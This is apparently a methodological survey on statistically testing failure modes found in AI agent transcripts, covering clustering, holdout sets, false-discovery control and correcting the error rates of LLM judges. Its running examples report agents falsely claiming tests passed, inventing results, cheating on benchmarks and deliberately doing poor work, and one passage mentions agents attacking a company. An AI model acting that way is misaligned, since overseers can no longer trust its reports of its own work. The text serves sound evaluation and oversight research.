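Clustering the same log twice may produce different failure types. *AgentGrad* (2026) measures this for a language model that groups written feedback on how to improve a system of agents. The paper repeats the grouping five times on the same feedback and compares the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. Agreement was 0.515 on one benchmark and 0.412 on another. The groupings partly agreed, but a team that ran the procedure only once could easily have ended up with a different list of types.

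*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clustered 1,253 benchmark tasks mainly by which of 18 models failed them. The main run produced 25 clusters, and a later run produced 23. The main run's average silhouette was only 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. Silhouette compares a task's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. Giving more weight to the tasks' wording produced 8 to 15 clusters and left up to 45% of the tasks unassigned.

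A higher silhouette score doesn't necessarily mean that the clusters are more informative. In Saban's data on longer conversations, six clusters had a score of 0.92, but the largest contained 162 tasks that all five models failed, and another contained 42 that none failed. Tasks with nearly identical results are easy to separate from the rest, even if the models failed them for different reasons.

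Results from small samples are mixed. *TRUE* (2026) compares the failure modes found in repeated subsamples, some with as few as ten or twenty examples. The average overlap between lists, measured as the number of shared modes divided by the number of distinct modes across both lists, was at least 0.59. For two lists of five modes, sharing three gives 0.43 and sharing four gives 0.67. The order of importance varied more than the list, so fixing only the top-ranked failure may be risky. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports that stability remained high when the researchers changed the clustering settings.

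Clusters can be stable without matching the types that people recognise. *LOGOS* (2025) matched automatically generated clusters to a list of known failure types in multi-agent systems. Two known types, a conversation that restarts and an agent that withholds information, had no matching cluster. Eight clusters matched no known type. "Incorrect verification" was spread over three clusters, while one cluster matched three different types. The eight unmatched clusters may include real failures that the list lacks, such as mishandled logins, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the clusters or the list is wrong.

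Written definitions make clusters easier to check, and later counts then depend on the definitions rather than on where an algorithm drew its boundaries. Huang and colleagues have a language model compare failures in pairs and judge whether they share a mechanism. If the model can't write a description that fits the whole group and excludes similar failures, the group stays unresolved. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) grouped descriptions of failures into 16 clusters and banned vague words such as "communicate" and "verify" from their names. The researchers then sorted the clusters into four stages of a dialogue and wrote a separate judge prompt for each stage. The judge labelled every transcript without seeing the clusters, and the researchers checked its labels against those of three experts.

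### Testing a cluster on the data that formed it

Stable clusters may not be distinct kinds of failure. Suppose an analyst measures one quantity in 100 transcripts, and the values all come from one normal distribution. She splits them at the mean into a low group and a high group of 50 each, then uses a t-test to check whether the groups differ.

On average, the group means lie about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the centre, so the gap between them is about 1.6. The standard deviation within each group is only about 0.6 of the original, because each group contains only half of the distribution. The standard error of the gap is 0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.12, and t is 1.6/0.12, or about 13. The p-value is far below one in a billion, even though all the data come from one population. A new sample would give almost the same result and lead to the same false conclusion.

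Clustering algorithms place similar observations together, often in many dimensions, so the resulting groups differ even when the data contain no structure. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes how such differences can be artefacts of the clustering step. In simulations with no real structure, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, found that ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters contained the true value only 37% of the time, compared with 91% when the clusters were strongly separated. The error is therefore worst for weak clusters, where the analyst most needs a test.

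Shuffling the data solves the problem only if the analyst repeats the clustering after each shuffle. Saban shuffled each model's results across tasks 1,000 times but, to save computation, recalculated the silhouette each time with the labels from the real data. The shuffled data averaged −0.085, and no shuffle reached the real data's 0.140. But those labels were fitted to the real data, so they would fit it better than shuffled data even if there were no distinct clusters. The same test would wrongly find two groups in the 100 normal values. If the analyst kept the "low" and "high" labels and shuffled the values, no shuffle would come near a t of 13.

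Saban's predictions for new models are better evidence. Saban rebuilt the clusters without one model's results, then predicted which clusters that model would often fail, using the most similar of the other models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions averaged 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. The clusters therefore help predict where a new model will fail, though this doesn't establish that there are 25 distinct kinds of failure.

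### Selective inference and data thinning

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that testing on fresh data does not fix the t-test. They clustered one half of a data set with no real clusters, assigned each observation in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested only the second half. The p-values were still far too small. In the example with normal values, splitting 100 new values at the old mean again gives a t of about 13, because the analyst sorts the new values by the same quantity that she then compares.

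Gao and colleagues address this with selective inference, which accounts for how the analyst chose the hypothesis. They compare the observed gap between two clusters only with the gaps in data sets that would have produced the same two clusters. To identify those gaps, they move the clusters together or apart along the line between their means and check when the algorithm would still find them. In one example, the gap was 4, and the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any gap of at least 2.8. The p-value is the probability that a gap arising by chance is at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8.

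This requires strong assumptions. The observations must be independent, the measurements must follow a normal distribution with known variance, and the analyst must be able to work out when the algorithm would give the same clusters. A pipeline with embeddings, UMAP, HDBSCAN and a language model does not obviously meet any of these conditions. The test can also have low power. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) proposes adding randomness to the clustering, which increases power and works with any rule for merging clusters in a hierarchy.

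Data thinning splits each observation, rather than the sample, into independent parts that add up to the original. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023) show how to do this in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*. Suppose an agent made 12 failed tool calls. The analyst flips a coin for each call, putting seven in one part and five in the other. If such counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a constant rate, the two parts are independent. She can then cluster the transcripts on the first part and test the clusters on the second. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) extends the idea to more distributions and shows that ordinary sample splitting is a special case.

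Failed tool calls often come in bursts because agents retry. When thinning splits the failure counts into two parts, a transcript with many failures in one part tends to have many in the other, so the parts aren't independent and the test gives too many false alarms. A single yes/no result, such as whether the agent lied, can't be thinned.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten compared these methods on blood cells whose types were known. They clustered 1,000 cells of one type and tested 1,000 genes that should not have differed between the clusters. Ordinary tests produced p-values that were much too small. Thinning reduced the problem without removing it. Selective inference came close to the correct result, but small changes in how the data were prepared made its results much worse. In a mixture of two cell types, ordinary tests flagged 800 genes, while the corrected methods flagged between 644 and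 714. The corrections made less difference there because the two types were easy to tell apart.

### Discovery and holdout sets

Most evaluators want to know whether transcripts that match a description fail more often than others, or more often than a tolerated rate, not whether two clusters are distinct populations. To find out, the analyst can form clusters on a discovery set, turn each one into a fixed rule, and apply the rules to a separate holdout set.

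The test is valid even if the boundary between clusters is arbitrary. For example, an analyst could split the discovery transcripts at their average length, apply the same cut-off to the holdout set, and test whether long transcripts contain more false test reports than short ones. This is valid because she groups the transcripts by length without using the failure label. If the test finds a difference, the failure is associated with length, but the transcripts may still form a single population with a smooth range of lengths.

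The rule must not use the outcome that the analyst is testing. If a judge reads the final score before deciding whether a transcript fits "careless planning", it may apply that label more readily to failed runs. Pipelines like OpenAI's cluster only transcripts that already show signs of trouble, so comparing those clusters with successful runs means little. The analyst should instead apply a cluster's description to all holdout transcripts, including successful ones, and test how often it fits.

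The outcome also has to describe the unit being clustered. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) clustered every sentence of the models' reasoning and counted all sentences in a solution as failed if the final answer was wrong. Harmless sentences therefore got the same label as the one that caused the error. Because all sentences in a solution share one outcome, a cluster of 500 sentences from 30 solutions provides far fewer than 500 independent results.

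The analyst must also keep blocks intact when splitting the data. In the running example, each set would contain 100 tasks, with all ten runs of each task. If a badly worded task had five runs in each set, it could produce a candidate in the first set and confirm it in the second.

Testing on a holdout set has less power than testing on the full log. Even if all transcripts are independent, a holdout set of 1,000 must contain at least 16 cases of a failure to reject a tolerated rate of 1% at the 0.05 level. A failure with a true rate of 2% would reach that number about 85% of the time, compared with 97% power for the full log. At a true rate of 1.5%, power falls from 60% with the full log to 43% with the holdout set.

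The holdout set also gives a less biased estimate of the failure rate, so a report should use that estimate. Analysts tend to select a candidate when its count happens to be high, so its rate in the discovery set tends to be too high. In the 2026 simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, ordinary 90% intervals for the largest of many estimates contained the true value less than 1% of the time when there were no real differences.

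### Revising hypotheses on one log

A holdout set protects against false findings only if the analyst doesn't use its results to revise the candidates. Suppose a candidate matches 14 of 1,000 holdout transcripts, which gives a p-value of about 0.13. The analyst reads some of the transcripts that didn't match, finds two near misses, and broadens the description to include them. The candidate now matches 16 transcripts and passes the test, but the new p-value is invalid because she fitted the description to the holdout set.

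A language model can make hundreds of such revisions in an hour, and an automated system may do so without recording them. With 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Successive versions of one description overlap, so the actual chance would usually be lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how the system chose each revision.

Repantis and colleagues require that any errors an auditor examines to propose candidates come from examples outside both the discovery set and the holdout set. This makes three sets, because they already use the discovery set for a first round of tests. They also warn that repeatedly splitting the same stored results shows how sensitive a finding is to the split but doesn't independently confirm it.

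An analyst can make some revisions to her candidates between tests if she learns little from each test. Suppose she can submit five candidates and learns only whether each one passes. Her second candidate can depend on one result, her third on two results, and so on. For a fixed way of responding to the results, she could submit at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different candidates. A Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05/31, or about 0.0016, therefore accounts for every candidate she could submit. The argument fails if she also sees which transcripts matched, because she could then respond in far too many ways.

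In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which lets an analyst ask many more questions of the same holdout set. She works freely on the discovery set and sends each question to a program that can access both sets. If the two sets give similar answers, the program returns the one from the discovery set, so she learns almost nothing new about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops after returning a set number of holdout answers. The method comes from differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the answers.

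The reusable holdout suits large logs and large effects. In a holdout set of 1,000 transcripts, a failure rate of 1% or 2% has a sampling error of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Adding enough noise to protect the data could easily hide the difference between a 1% rate and a 2% rate. For a log of 2,000 transcripts, it is usually better to finish revising the candidates on the discovery set and test them once. If the analyst later has a better idea, she can collect new transcripts to test it.

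### Nine descriptions of one failure

Suppose a search reports twelve findings. Nine describe the same real failure in different words, such as "claims that tests passed", "invents test results" and "reports success without testing". The other three are false. The FDP is 3/12, or 25%, but a developer reading the list will see four distinct claims, three of which are false.

The extra versions also move false findings further down the p-value ranking, where BH's limits are higher. With 200 candidates and a level of 0.10, three false candidates with p-values of 0.004 pass alongside the nine versions, because the limit for the twelfth-smallest p-value is 0.006. If the analyst first merges the nine versions into one, the limit for the fourth-smallest is about 0.002, and only the real failure passes.

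Duplicates of a false finding, by contrast, make the FDP vary more from one log to the next. If one chance pattern appears under nine names, all nine may pass together. The FDR can still be under control on average, but more of the false findings arrive in large groups. In their controlled audit, Repantis and colleagues found that five of the six patterns that passed both stages involved long chains of lookups. They interpret the five as signs of one common pattern, not as separate failures.

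Analysts should therefore merge duplicates before testing. They can compare the wording of the descriptions and check how many discovery transcripts each pair shares. High overlap alone doesn't justify a merge, since an agent that invents test results may also lie about saving files, and those failures may need different fixes. Analysts should also choose which description to keep before seeing any holdout p-values. Merging findings afterwards changes the list that BH controlled, so its limit on the false discovery rate may no longer hold.

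### Testing along a hierarchy of types

The analyst can also arrange related candidates in a hierarchy. She tests broad types first, then tests specific failures only within the types that pass. Broad types contain more cases, so they can be easier to detect, and skipping the failures within types that don't pass reduces the number of tests.

Suppose the 200 candidates belong to 20 broad types with ten candidates each, and four types pass the first round. In 2014, Yoav Benjamini and Marina Bogomolov proposed a second round that runs BH within each selected type, with its level multiplied by the share of types selected. Here the level is 0.10 × 4/20 = 0.02, and the strictest limit within a type is 0.02/10 = 0.002. If BH were run on all 200 candidates together, the strictest limit would be 0.0005. Using 0.10 within each selected type would raise it to 0.01, but would not correct for having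 selected the most promising types.

The rule controls the FDP averaged across the selected types, so a type with one false finding counts as much as a type with ten true ones. The share of false findings in the combined list can be higher than this average. The basic proof also assumes that p-values from different types are independent, which is doubtful when the same transcripts contain several kinds of failure.

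The first round can miss a failure if changes within a type cancel out. Suppose false test reports rise from 10 to 31 between the old model and the new one, while false claims about saved files fall from 40 to 19. The total for "false claims about its own work" stays at 50, so a test of the total detects no change. The analyst can avoid this by basing the first test on the smallest p-value among the specific failures, adjusted for their number. That test is better than a test of the total at finding a single large change, but worse at finding small increases across all ten failures.

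She must also fix the hierarchy before testing. If a language model rearranges the types after seeing which candidates have small p-values, it can group those candidates together and make their parent type pass the test.

### Failure types that have not appeared yet

A log may not contain every type of failure that the model can produce. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next transcript shows a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of transcripts. If 7 failure types each appear in exactly one of 2,000 independent transcripts, the estimated chance is 7/2,000, or 0.35%.

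The estimate comes from treating each transcript in turn as if it were the next one. A transcript shows a type that appears nowhere else in the log only if that type occurs exactly once. This is true of 7 of the 2,000 transcripts, if no transcript has more than one of these types. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and its standard error would be about 0.18 percentage points if three other types appeared exactly twice. Li, Hays and colleagues' method gives an upper bound on the same probability.

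Repeated runs can make the estimate far too low, because a type caused by one unusual task may appear in several of its ten runs and no longer count as a type seen once. The analyst can instead count the types that occurred in only one task. If there are 12 such types among the 200 tasks, the chance that a new task, run ten times, would show a new type is about 12/200, or 6%.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst defines the types. A judge that describes the same failure in slightly different words creates many types with one case each, which raises the estimate. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 24 leaves rare failures unassigned, so no type has only one case and the estimate is zero. An analyst who wants to use Good-Turing therefore has to read and classify the transcripts that the clustering left out.

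## Errors by the models that read the transcripts

The tests in the previous sections assume that every label is correct. If a judge supplied the labels in the running example, many of the 31 false test reports could be the judge's mistakes. Even if the model never made a false report, a judge with a 1.5% false positive rate would flag about 30 of 2,000 transcripts.

FDR control doesn't correct for the judge's errors, because it only covers the hypotheses that the analyst tests, and with a judge's labels as data, those are about how often the judge applies a label. Suppose the new model's writing style leads the judge to mislabel its transcripts for all 200 candidate failure modes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can then report all 200, because the label rates differ between the models even though the behaviour doesn't.

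### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags. Its specificity is the share of clean transcripts it does not flag. Its precision is the share of its flags that are real failures.

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 transcripts in a log contain the failure, a true rate of 0.5%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 45 of those 50, along with 2% of the 9,950 clean transcripts, which is 199. Only 45 of its 244 flags are correct, a precision of 18%. It flags 2.4% of all transcripts, almost five times the true failure rate.

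Precision depends heavily on how common the failure is. If 20% of the transcripts contained it, the same judge would flag 1,800 failures and 160 clean transcripts, for a precision of 92%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the judge labels 98.0% of the original log correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

Evaluators often work with rates this low. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, judges marked between 0% and 1.9% of real transcripts as severe cases, depending on the behaviour and the source of the transcripts. Judges with a specificity of 98% could produce the highest of these rates from false positives alone. Their near-zero rates on one source suggest that their specificity was much higher there, but it could differ on the other source.

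### Correcting the rate

If the analyst knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, she can work back from the flags to the true rate. The share of transcripts flagged is

sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from work on medical screening tests:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

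In the example, this is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044/0.88, or 0.5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language-model judges and shows that uncorrected labels overstate low rates and understate high ones. For this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of about 17%, so its labels overstate the rate of any failure rarer than that.

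In practice, the analyst estimates sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have labelled, and the test should account for the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula adds up the uncertainty from the log, the labelled clean transcripts and the labelled failures. With 200 labelled clean transcripts and 50 labelled failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is 1.1 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from uncertainty in the specificity. An analyst who treated the 98% specificity as exact would understate the standard error as 0.18 points.

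With a tolerated rate of 0.2%, a test on the raw flags gives a p-value close to zero. After the correction, the estimate is 0.3 percentage points above the tolerated rate, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and the p-value is about 0.4. BH should use the corrected p-value. To distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero with this method, people would have to label about 7,400 clean transcripts, which is most of a log this size.

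Small sets of labels can also produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether the items a model recommends exist in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The formula above treats transcripts as independent. If the logs contain blocks of related transcripts, the analyst can resample whole blocks and draw new values for sensitivity and specificity each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis repeats the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling whole papers and redrawing sensitivity and specificity.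 None of the labelled pairs consisted of two comments written by people, so applying the same sensitivity and specificity to such pairs is an untested assumption, as the paper acknowledges.

### When the judge treats two models differently

A judge's errors would matter less in a comparison if they affected both models equally. Suppose the new model and the reference model each fail in 0.5% of 10,000 transcripts. The judge's specificity is 98% on the new model's transcripts but 99% on the reference model's, perhaps because the new model's phrasing of its reports confuses the judge.

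| | New model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 50 | 50 |
| Failures flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Clean transcripts flagged | 199 | about 100 |
| Total flags | 244 | about 145 |
| Precision | 18% | 31% |

The difference of about 100 flags has a z of about 5 and a two-sided p-value of roughly 3 in 10 million, even though the models behave alike. A better reference sample would not help, and a larger log would make the problem worse, since z would rise to about 16 with ten times as many transcripts.

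Applying one set of error rates to both models makes the false difference slightly larger. Using the new model's specificity of 98% for both models gives the reference model a corrected rate of −0.6% and widens the gap from 1.0 to 1.1 percentage points. The correction divides by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it magnifies any mismatch between the models, severely when the judge is poor (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). In one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw labels.

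The same problem occurred with real answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark. One judge had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. For rare failures, however, a small difference in J provides little reassurance. In the example, J is 0.88 for one model and 0.89 for the other. To detect the difference in specificity with 80% power, people would have to label about 2,300 clean transcripts from each model.

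### Using human labels directly

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average error on a random sample and subtracts it from the judge's failure rate for the whole log. Suppose people label 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from the log and find five failures, while the judge flags 24 of the same transcripts. The judge overstates the rate by 1.9 percentage points in this sample. Subtracting that from the judge's 2.44% for the whole log gives a corrected estimate of 0.54%.

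Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the analyst to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It also works when the judge makes different errors on different models, provided she draws a separate random sample for each model. But Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that it can be biased if the labelled transcripts come from a different mix than the log, whereas Rogan-Gladen remains valid as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

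A judge with many false flags can add more noise than information. In the example, the standard error is 0.45 percentage points with the judge's labels and 0.22 with only the 1,000 human labels. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. The best weight here is about 0.17, which lowers the standard error to 0.21, so the judge's labels add almost nothing. If the failure occurred in 20% of transcripts, the same judge would reduce the standard error by almost half.

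The corrected estimate and its standard error can be used in ordinary statistical tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) checked nine such tests, each in 2,046 simulated settings with no real effect. The false alarm rates stayed close to their nominal levels even when the judge had several biases at once. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human labels, which is far too few for rare failures. If 0.5% of transcripts contain a failure, a random sample of 15 will contain none 93% of the time.

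### Which transcripts people should read

The analyst can get a more precise estimate from 1,000 labels if people read all 244 flagged transcripts and a random 756 of the others. The standard error then falls to about 0.10 percentage points, half of what PPI++ achieves with a random sample.

Although most unflagged transcripts are clean, reading only the flagged ones does not reveal how many failures the judge missed. If the log contained 100 failures and the judge's sensitivity were 45%, the judge would flag 45 failures and 198 clean transcripts, practically the same result as in the earlier example with 50 failures.

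Reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts lets the analyst put an upper limit on how many failures the judge missed. In the original example, the judge misses five, and there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them is among the 756 unflagged transcripts that people read. If people find no failures in that sample, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the judge missed at most 37, so the log contains between 45 and 82 failures, or 0.45% to 0.82% of its transcripts.

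Checking the flagged transcripts by hand can be enough to show that a failure rate is too high. If the highest tolerable rate is 0.2%, a log of 10,000 transcripts at that rate would contain 20 failures on average, and only about one such log in a million would contain 45 or more. Confirming 45 flagged failures therefore shows that the rate is too high, however many others the judge missed. Showing that a rate is acceptably low also requires checking the sample of unflagged transcripts.

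A team at NIST, a US government agency, used such confirmed flags in its analysis of cheating by AI agents. NIST states that people reviewed every reported case of successful cheating. It also warns that the review tool may have missed others and that the figures show detections, not absolute rates.

Confirming the flags also removes the false difference between the two models, because each has 45 confirmed cases. But comparing confirmed counts is fair only if the judge is equally sensitive to both models' failures. If it caught 90% of one model's failures and 45% of the other's, people would confirm 45 cases for one and about 22 for the other.

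When flagged transcripts are overrepresented among the human labels, the analyst has to weight the labels before calculating specificity. Suppose people read all 244 flagged transcripts and 244 unflagged ones, and all the unflagged ones are clean. The judge left 244 of the 443 clean transcripts in the sample unflagged, so the unweighted specificity is 55%. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represents about 40 in the log, and weighting for this gives the correct estimate of 98%.

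### A worked validation

The guide by Dubois and colleagues, whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes validation the sixth of seven steps. The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis, organises the logs, explores them and narrows the question to signals that a judge can detect. She then builds the judge, checks it against human labels, and only then uses its results. The guide recommends hiding the judge's labels from the human raters, sampling transcripts that the judge didn't flag, and repeating the validation whenever the underlying model changes.

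Its worked example looks for refusals among 1,247 transcripts of computer-security exercises. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many refusals, so the researchers wrote a prompt for a judge model to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the judge sometimes tried to continue the exercise instead of grading it.

A researcher labelled 400 transcripts for comparison. On the yes/no question of whether the agent refused, the judge had an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 0.998. It chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. (The guide names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next.)

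These results are excellent, but they are weaker evidence about rare failures than they seem. An F1 of 0.998 on 400 transcripts means that the judge made one mistake and that at least half of the transcripts were refusals, so at most 200 were clean. Even if the judge flagged none of the clean ones, its specificity could be as low as 98.5% at 95% confidence. At that specificity, it would wrongly flag about 30 of the 2,000 transcripts in the running example.

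While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up by claiming the task was unsolvable. They broadened the definition of indirect refusal to include this behaviour and compared the judge with the same labelled set again. This is a sensible way to improve a definition, but a new set of labels would measure the revised judge more fairly.

### Choices that multiply the tests

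An analyst who uses a judge also chooses its prompt, the model behind it and the score that counts as a failure. If she tries every combination of three prompts, four models and five cut-offs, she has 60 versions of each test, and each version is another chance of a false finding, as with repeated revisions of a description. A search with 200 candidates could then involve up to 12,000 tests, but BH would correct for only 200 of them.

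The analyst can have this problem even if she runs only one version of the analysis. Her choice of 7 as a cut-off depends on the data if she would have chosen 8 had the scores looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. She sees fewer of these choices when she delegates the work to a model. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine. It left much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents".

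Two recent tools record these choices so that other people can check them. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source package that AISI released in October 2026. The user writes a reusable file with the task context, the permitted labels and their definitions. Transect stores this vocabulary with the judge settings and each judgement, and its reports link every label to the part of the transcript it describes. Other evaluators can re-examine the stored results without calling the judge again.

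Transect also measures how stable the labels are. In a demonstration, one model labelled each of 580 outputs from a research agent five times under each of two sets of categories. All five labels matched for 81.7% of the outputs under one set and 82.1% under the other. Another check replaces the category names with neutral codes but keeps their definitions, to test whether the names affect the labels.

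Pilditch and colleagues stress that stable labels can still be wrong. If a judge made independent errors and falsely flagged 2% of clean transcripts each time, a majority vote of three judgements would reduce this to 0.12%, but the rate would stay at 2% if the judge misunderstood the definition in the same way each time. Transect's default is also a poor choice in a search for failures, because it picks the earliest successful attempt at a task when the user doesn't specify which attempts to analyse.

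Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses analysis plans for the same purpose. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (June 2026) describes how a coding agent writes a plan made up of query steps, which select and group the data, and reading steps, which send the data to a judge with a stated prompt. The user can inspect the plan and approve the reading steps before they run, and can trace each result to the computation that produced it.

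The plan in Transluce's demonstration is to select 200 successful runs from a software benchmark and have a judge model score each one for cheating from 1 to 10. A reader can easily see that this plan excludes failed runs. There are nine possible cut-offs for separating cheating from non-cheating runs, so the analyst should choose one before seeing the results.

A plan shows how the analyst got a result but not how many other plans she tried. According to Transluce's documentation page *Analysis Plans*, users can approve reading steps automatically, and unchanged steps reuse their stored results when a plan is re-run. This makes it easy to try many versions. It also means that an analyst who gets the same answer twice may only be seeing the stored result again. She can avoid both problems by settling every choice on the discovery set, then running the final version once on the holdout set.

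### How well judges agree with people

Recent studies of long agent transcripts report fairly high agreement between judges and people. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, three judges matched human labels on 126 transcripts with accuracies of 88% to 92% and kappas of 0.82 to 0.87. *iOSWorld* (2026), a study of phone agents, compared its judge with four annotators on 128 transcripts and found a kappa of at least 0.64 with each. It also tested five other judges, one of which tended to err in the opposite direction from all the rest, so changing the judge can change the direction of the bias.

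Judges agree with people less often when they have to combine evidence from many parts of a transcript. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 200 instances of coding-agent behaviour. The judges did well on narrow checks, such as which files the agent read, but worse on whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions across the whole log. In *EVIDENT*, people and judges rarely disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task, but disagreed more often about whether it had the right evidence. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in runs with hundreds of steps, where the judge must assess both the result and how the agent reached it.

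People find these judgements difficult too. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 931 transcripts as successes or failures, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which used 117 transcripts, agreement among the human annotators was 0.70 on one part of the data and 0.67 on the other, on a scale like kappa's. The model judges' agreement with people averaged 0.73 and 0.67 on the same two parts.

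A judge can agree with the majority vote of a group of experts more than the experts agree with one another. In *The Collaboration Tax*, four experts looked for invented values in long dialogues. Their agreement with one another was 0.40, while the judge's agreement with their majority vote was 0.71. The majority vote probably evens out differences in how strict the experts are, but it would not correct an error that most of them share.

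Agreement figures also depend on how researchers collect and count labels. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, but it counts cases that people marked as "ambiguous" as agreement with the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labelling form that showed people the judge's verdict, and the paper notes that this draws their answers toward it.

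Even a carefully measured kappa from a balanced sample doesn't apply to a log where failures are rare. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would have a kappa of 0.88 if half of the transcripts contained failures. In the log of 10,000 transcripts, its kappa is 0.30. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of labels used to estimate each.

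### Failures that people also miss

Every correction in this section assumes that the human labels are correct. Suppose people notice only 60% of the real failures in a set of long transcripts, and the judge flags exactly the same ones. The judge's measured sensitivity is 100%, even though it missed 40% of the failures, and the corrected failure rate includes only failures that people notice. If a better judge found some of the missed failures, they would count as false flags and lower its measured specificity.

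People and model judges can make the same errors when they see the same information. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, but with exactly the information the judge had. This design is good for testing whether the judge applies its instructions as an expert would, but it can't reveal a failure that doesn't appear in that information, such as a change to a file that the software never recorded.

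If people and the judge each read the whole log separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose people find 40 failures, the judge finds 45, and 36 are on both lists. The judge found 90% of the failures people found. If it also found 90% of the rest, the total is 45/0.9 = 50, one more than the 49 on the two lists combined. This estimate assumes the two miss failures independently. Subtle failures are harder for both to find, so the true total is probably higher.

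Planted failures give a more direct count of what people and judges miss. A program can check for some failures without relying on people or judges. For example, if an agent reports that its tests passed, a program can search the recorded tool calls for a command that ran them. This would settle most cases in the running example, provided the log records every command. No such check exists for a failure that depends on what the agent intended, such as deliberately doing poor work.

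## Tests on stored results: shuffled labels and held-out examples

When an evaluation is over and its labels are reliable, an analyst can test candidate failure modes on the stored results without running the model again. Repantis and colleagues designed JANUS to do this. It compares real candidates with meaningless ones made by shuffling the labels, then checks the candidates that survive on examples not used in the comparison.

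### How JANUS works

The analyst supplies a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as "the question needs a long chain of lookups". The properties can come from her own knowledge, a slice search or a language model, but she must fix the list before scoring any of them. She then does the following:

1. Split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set, and drop properties that hold for almost all or almost none of them.
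2. For each property, calculate the gap, which is the error rate of the discovery examples that have the property minus the error rate of those that don't.
3. Make decoys by shuffling the yes/no values of real properties across the discovery examples. A decoy holds for as many examples as the original, but only chance can link it to the errors.
4. For each possible cut-off on the size of the gap, count the real properties and the decoys that reach it. Multiply the number of decoys by the ratio of real properties to decoys in the whole list, then divide by the number of real properties that reached the cut-off. The result is an estimate of the false discovery proportion (FDP).
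5. Choose the lowest cut-off at which the estimate is at most 0.10, and keep every property that reaches it.
6. Recalculate the gaps on the holdout set. Confirm a property if its gap has the same sign as before and is at least ten percentage points.

With ten properties and 200 decoys, each decoy that reaches the cut-off counts as 0.05 false findings. If six properties and 12 decoys reach it, the estimated FDP is 0.6/6, or 0.10, and all six properties go on to the holdout check.

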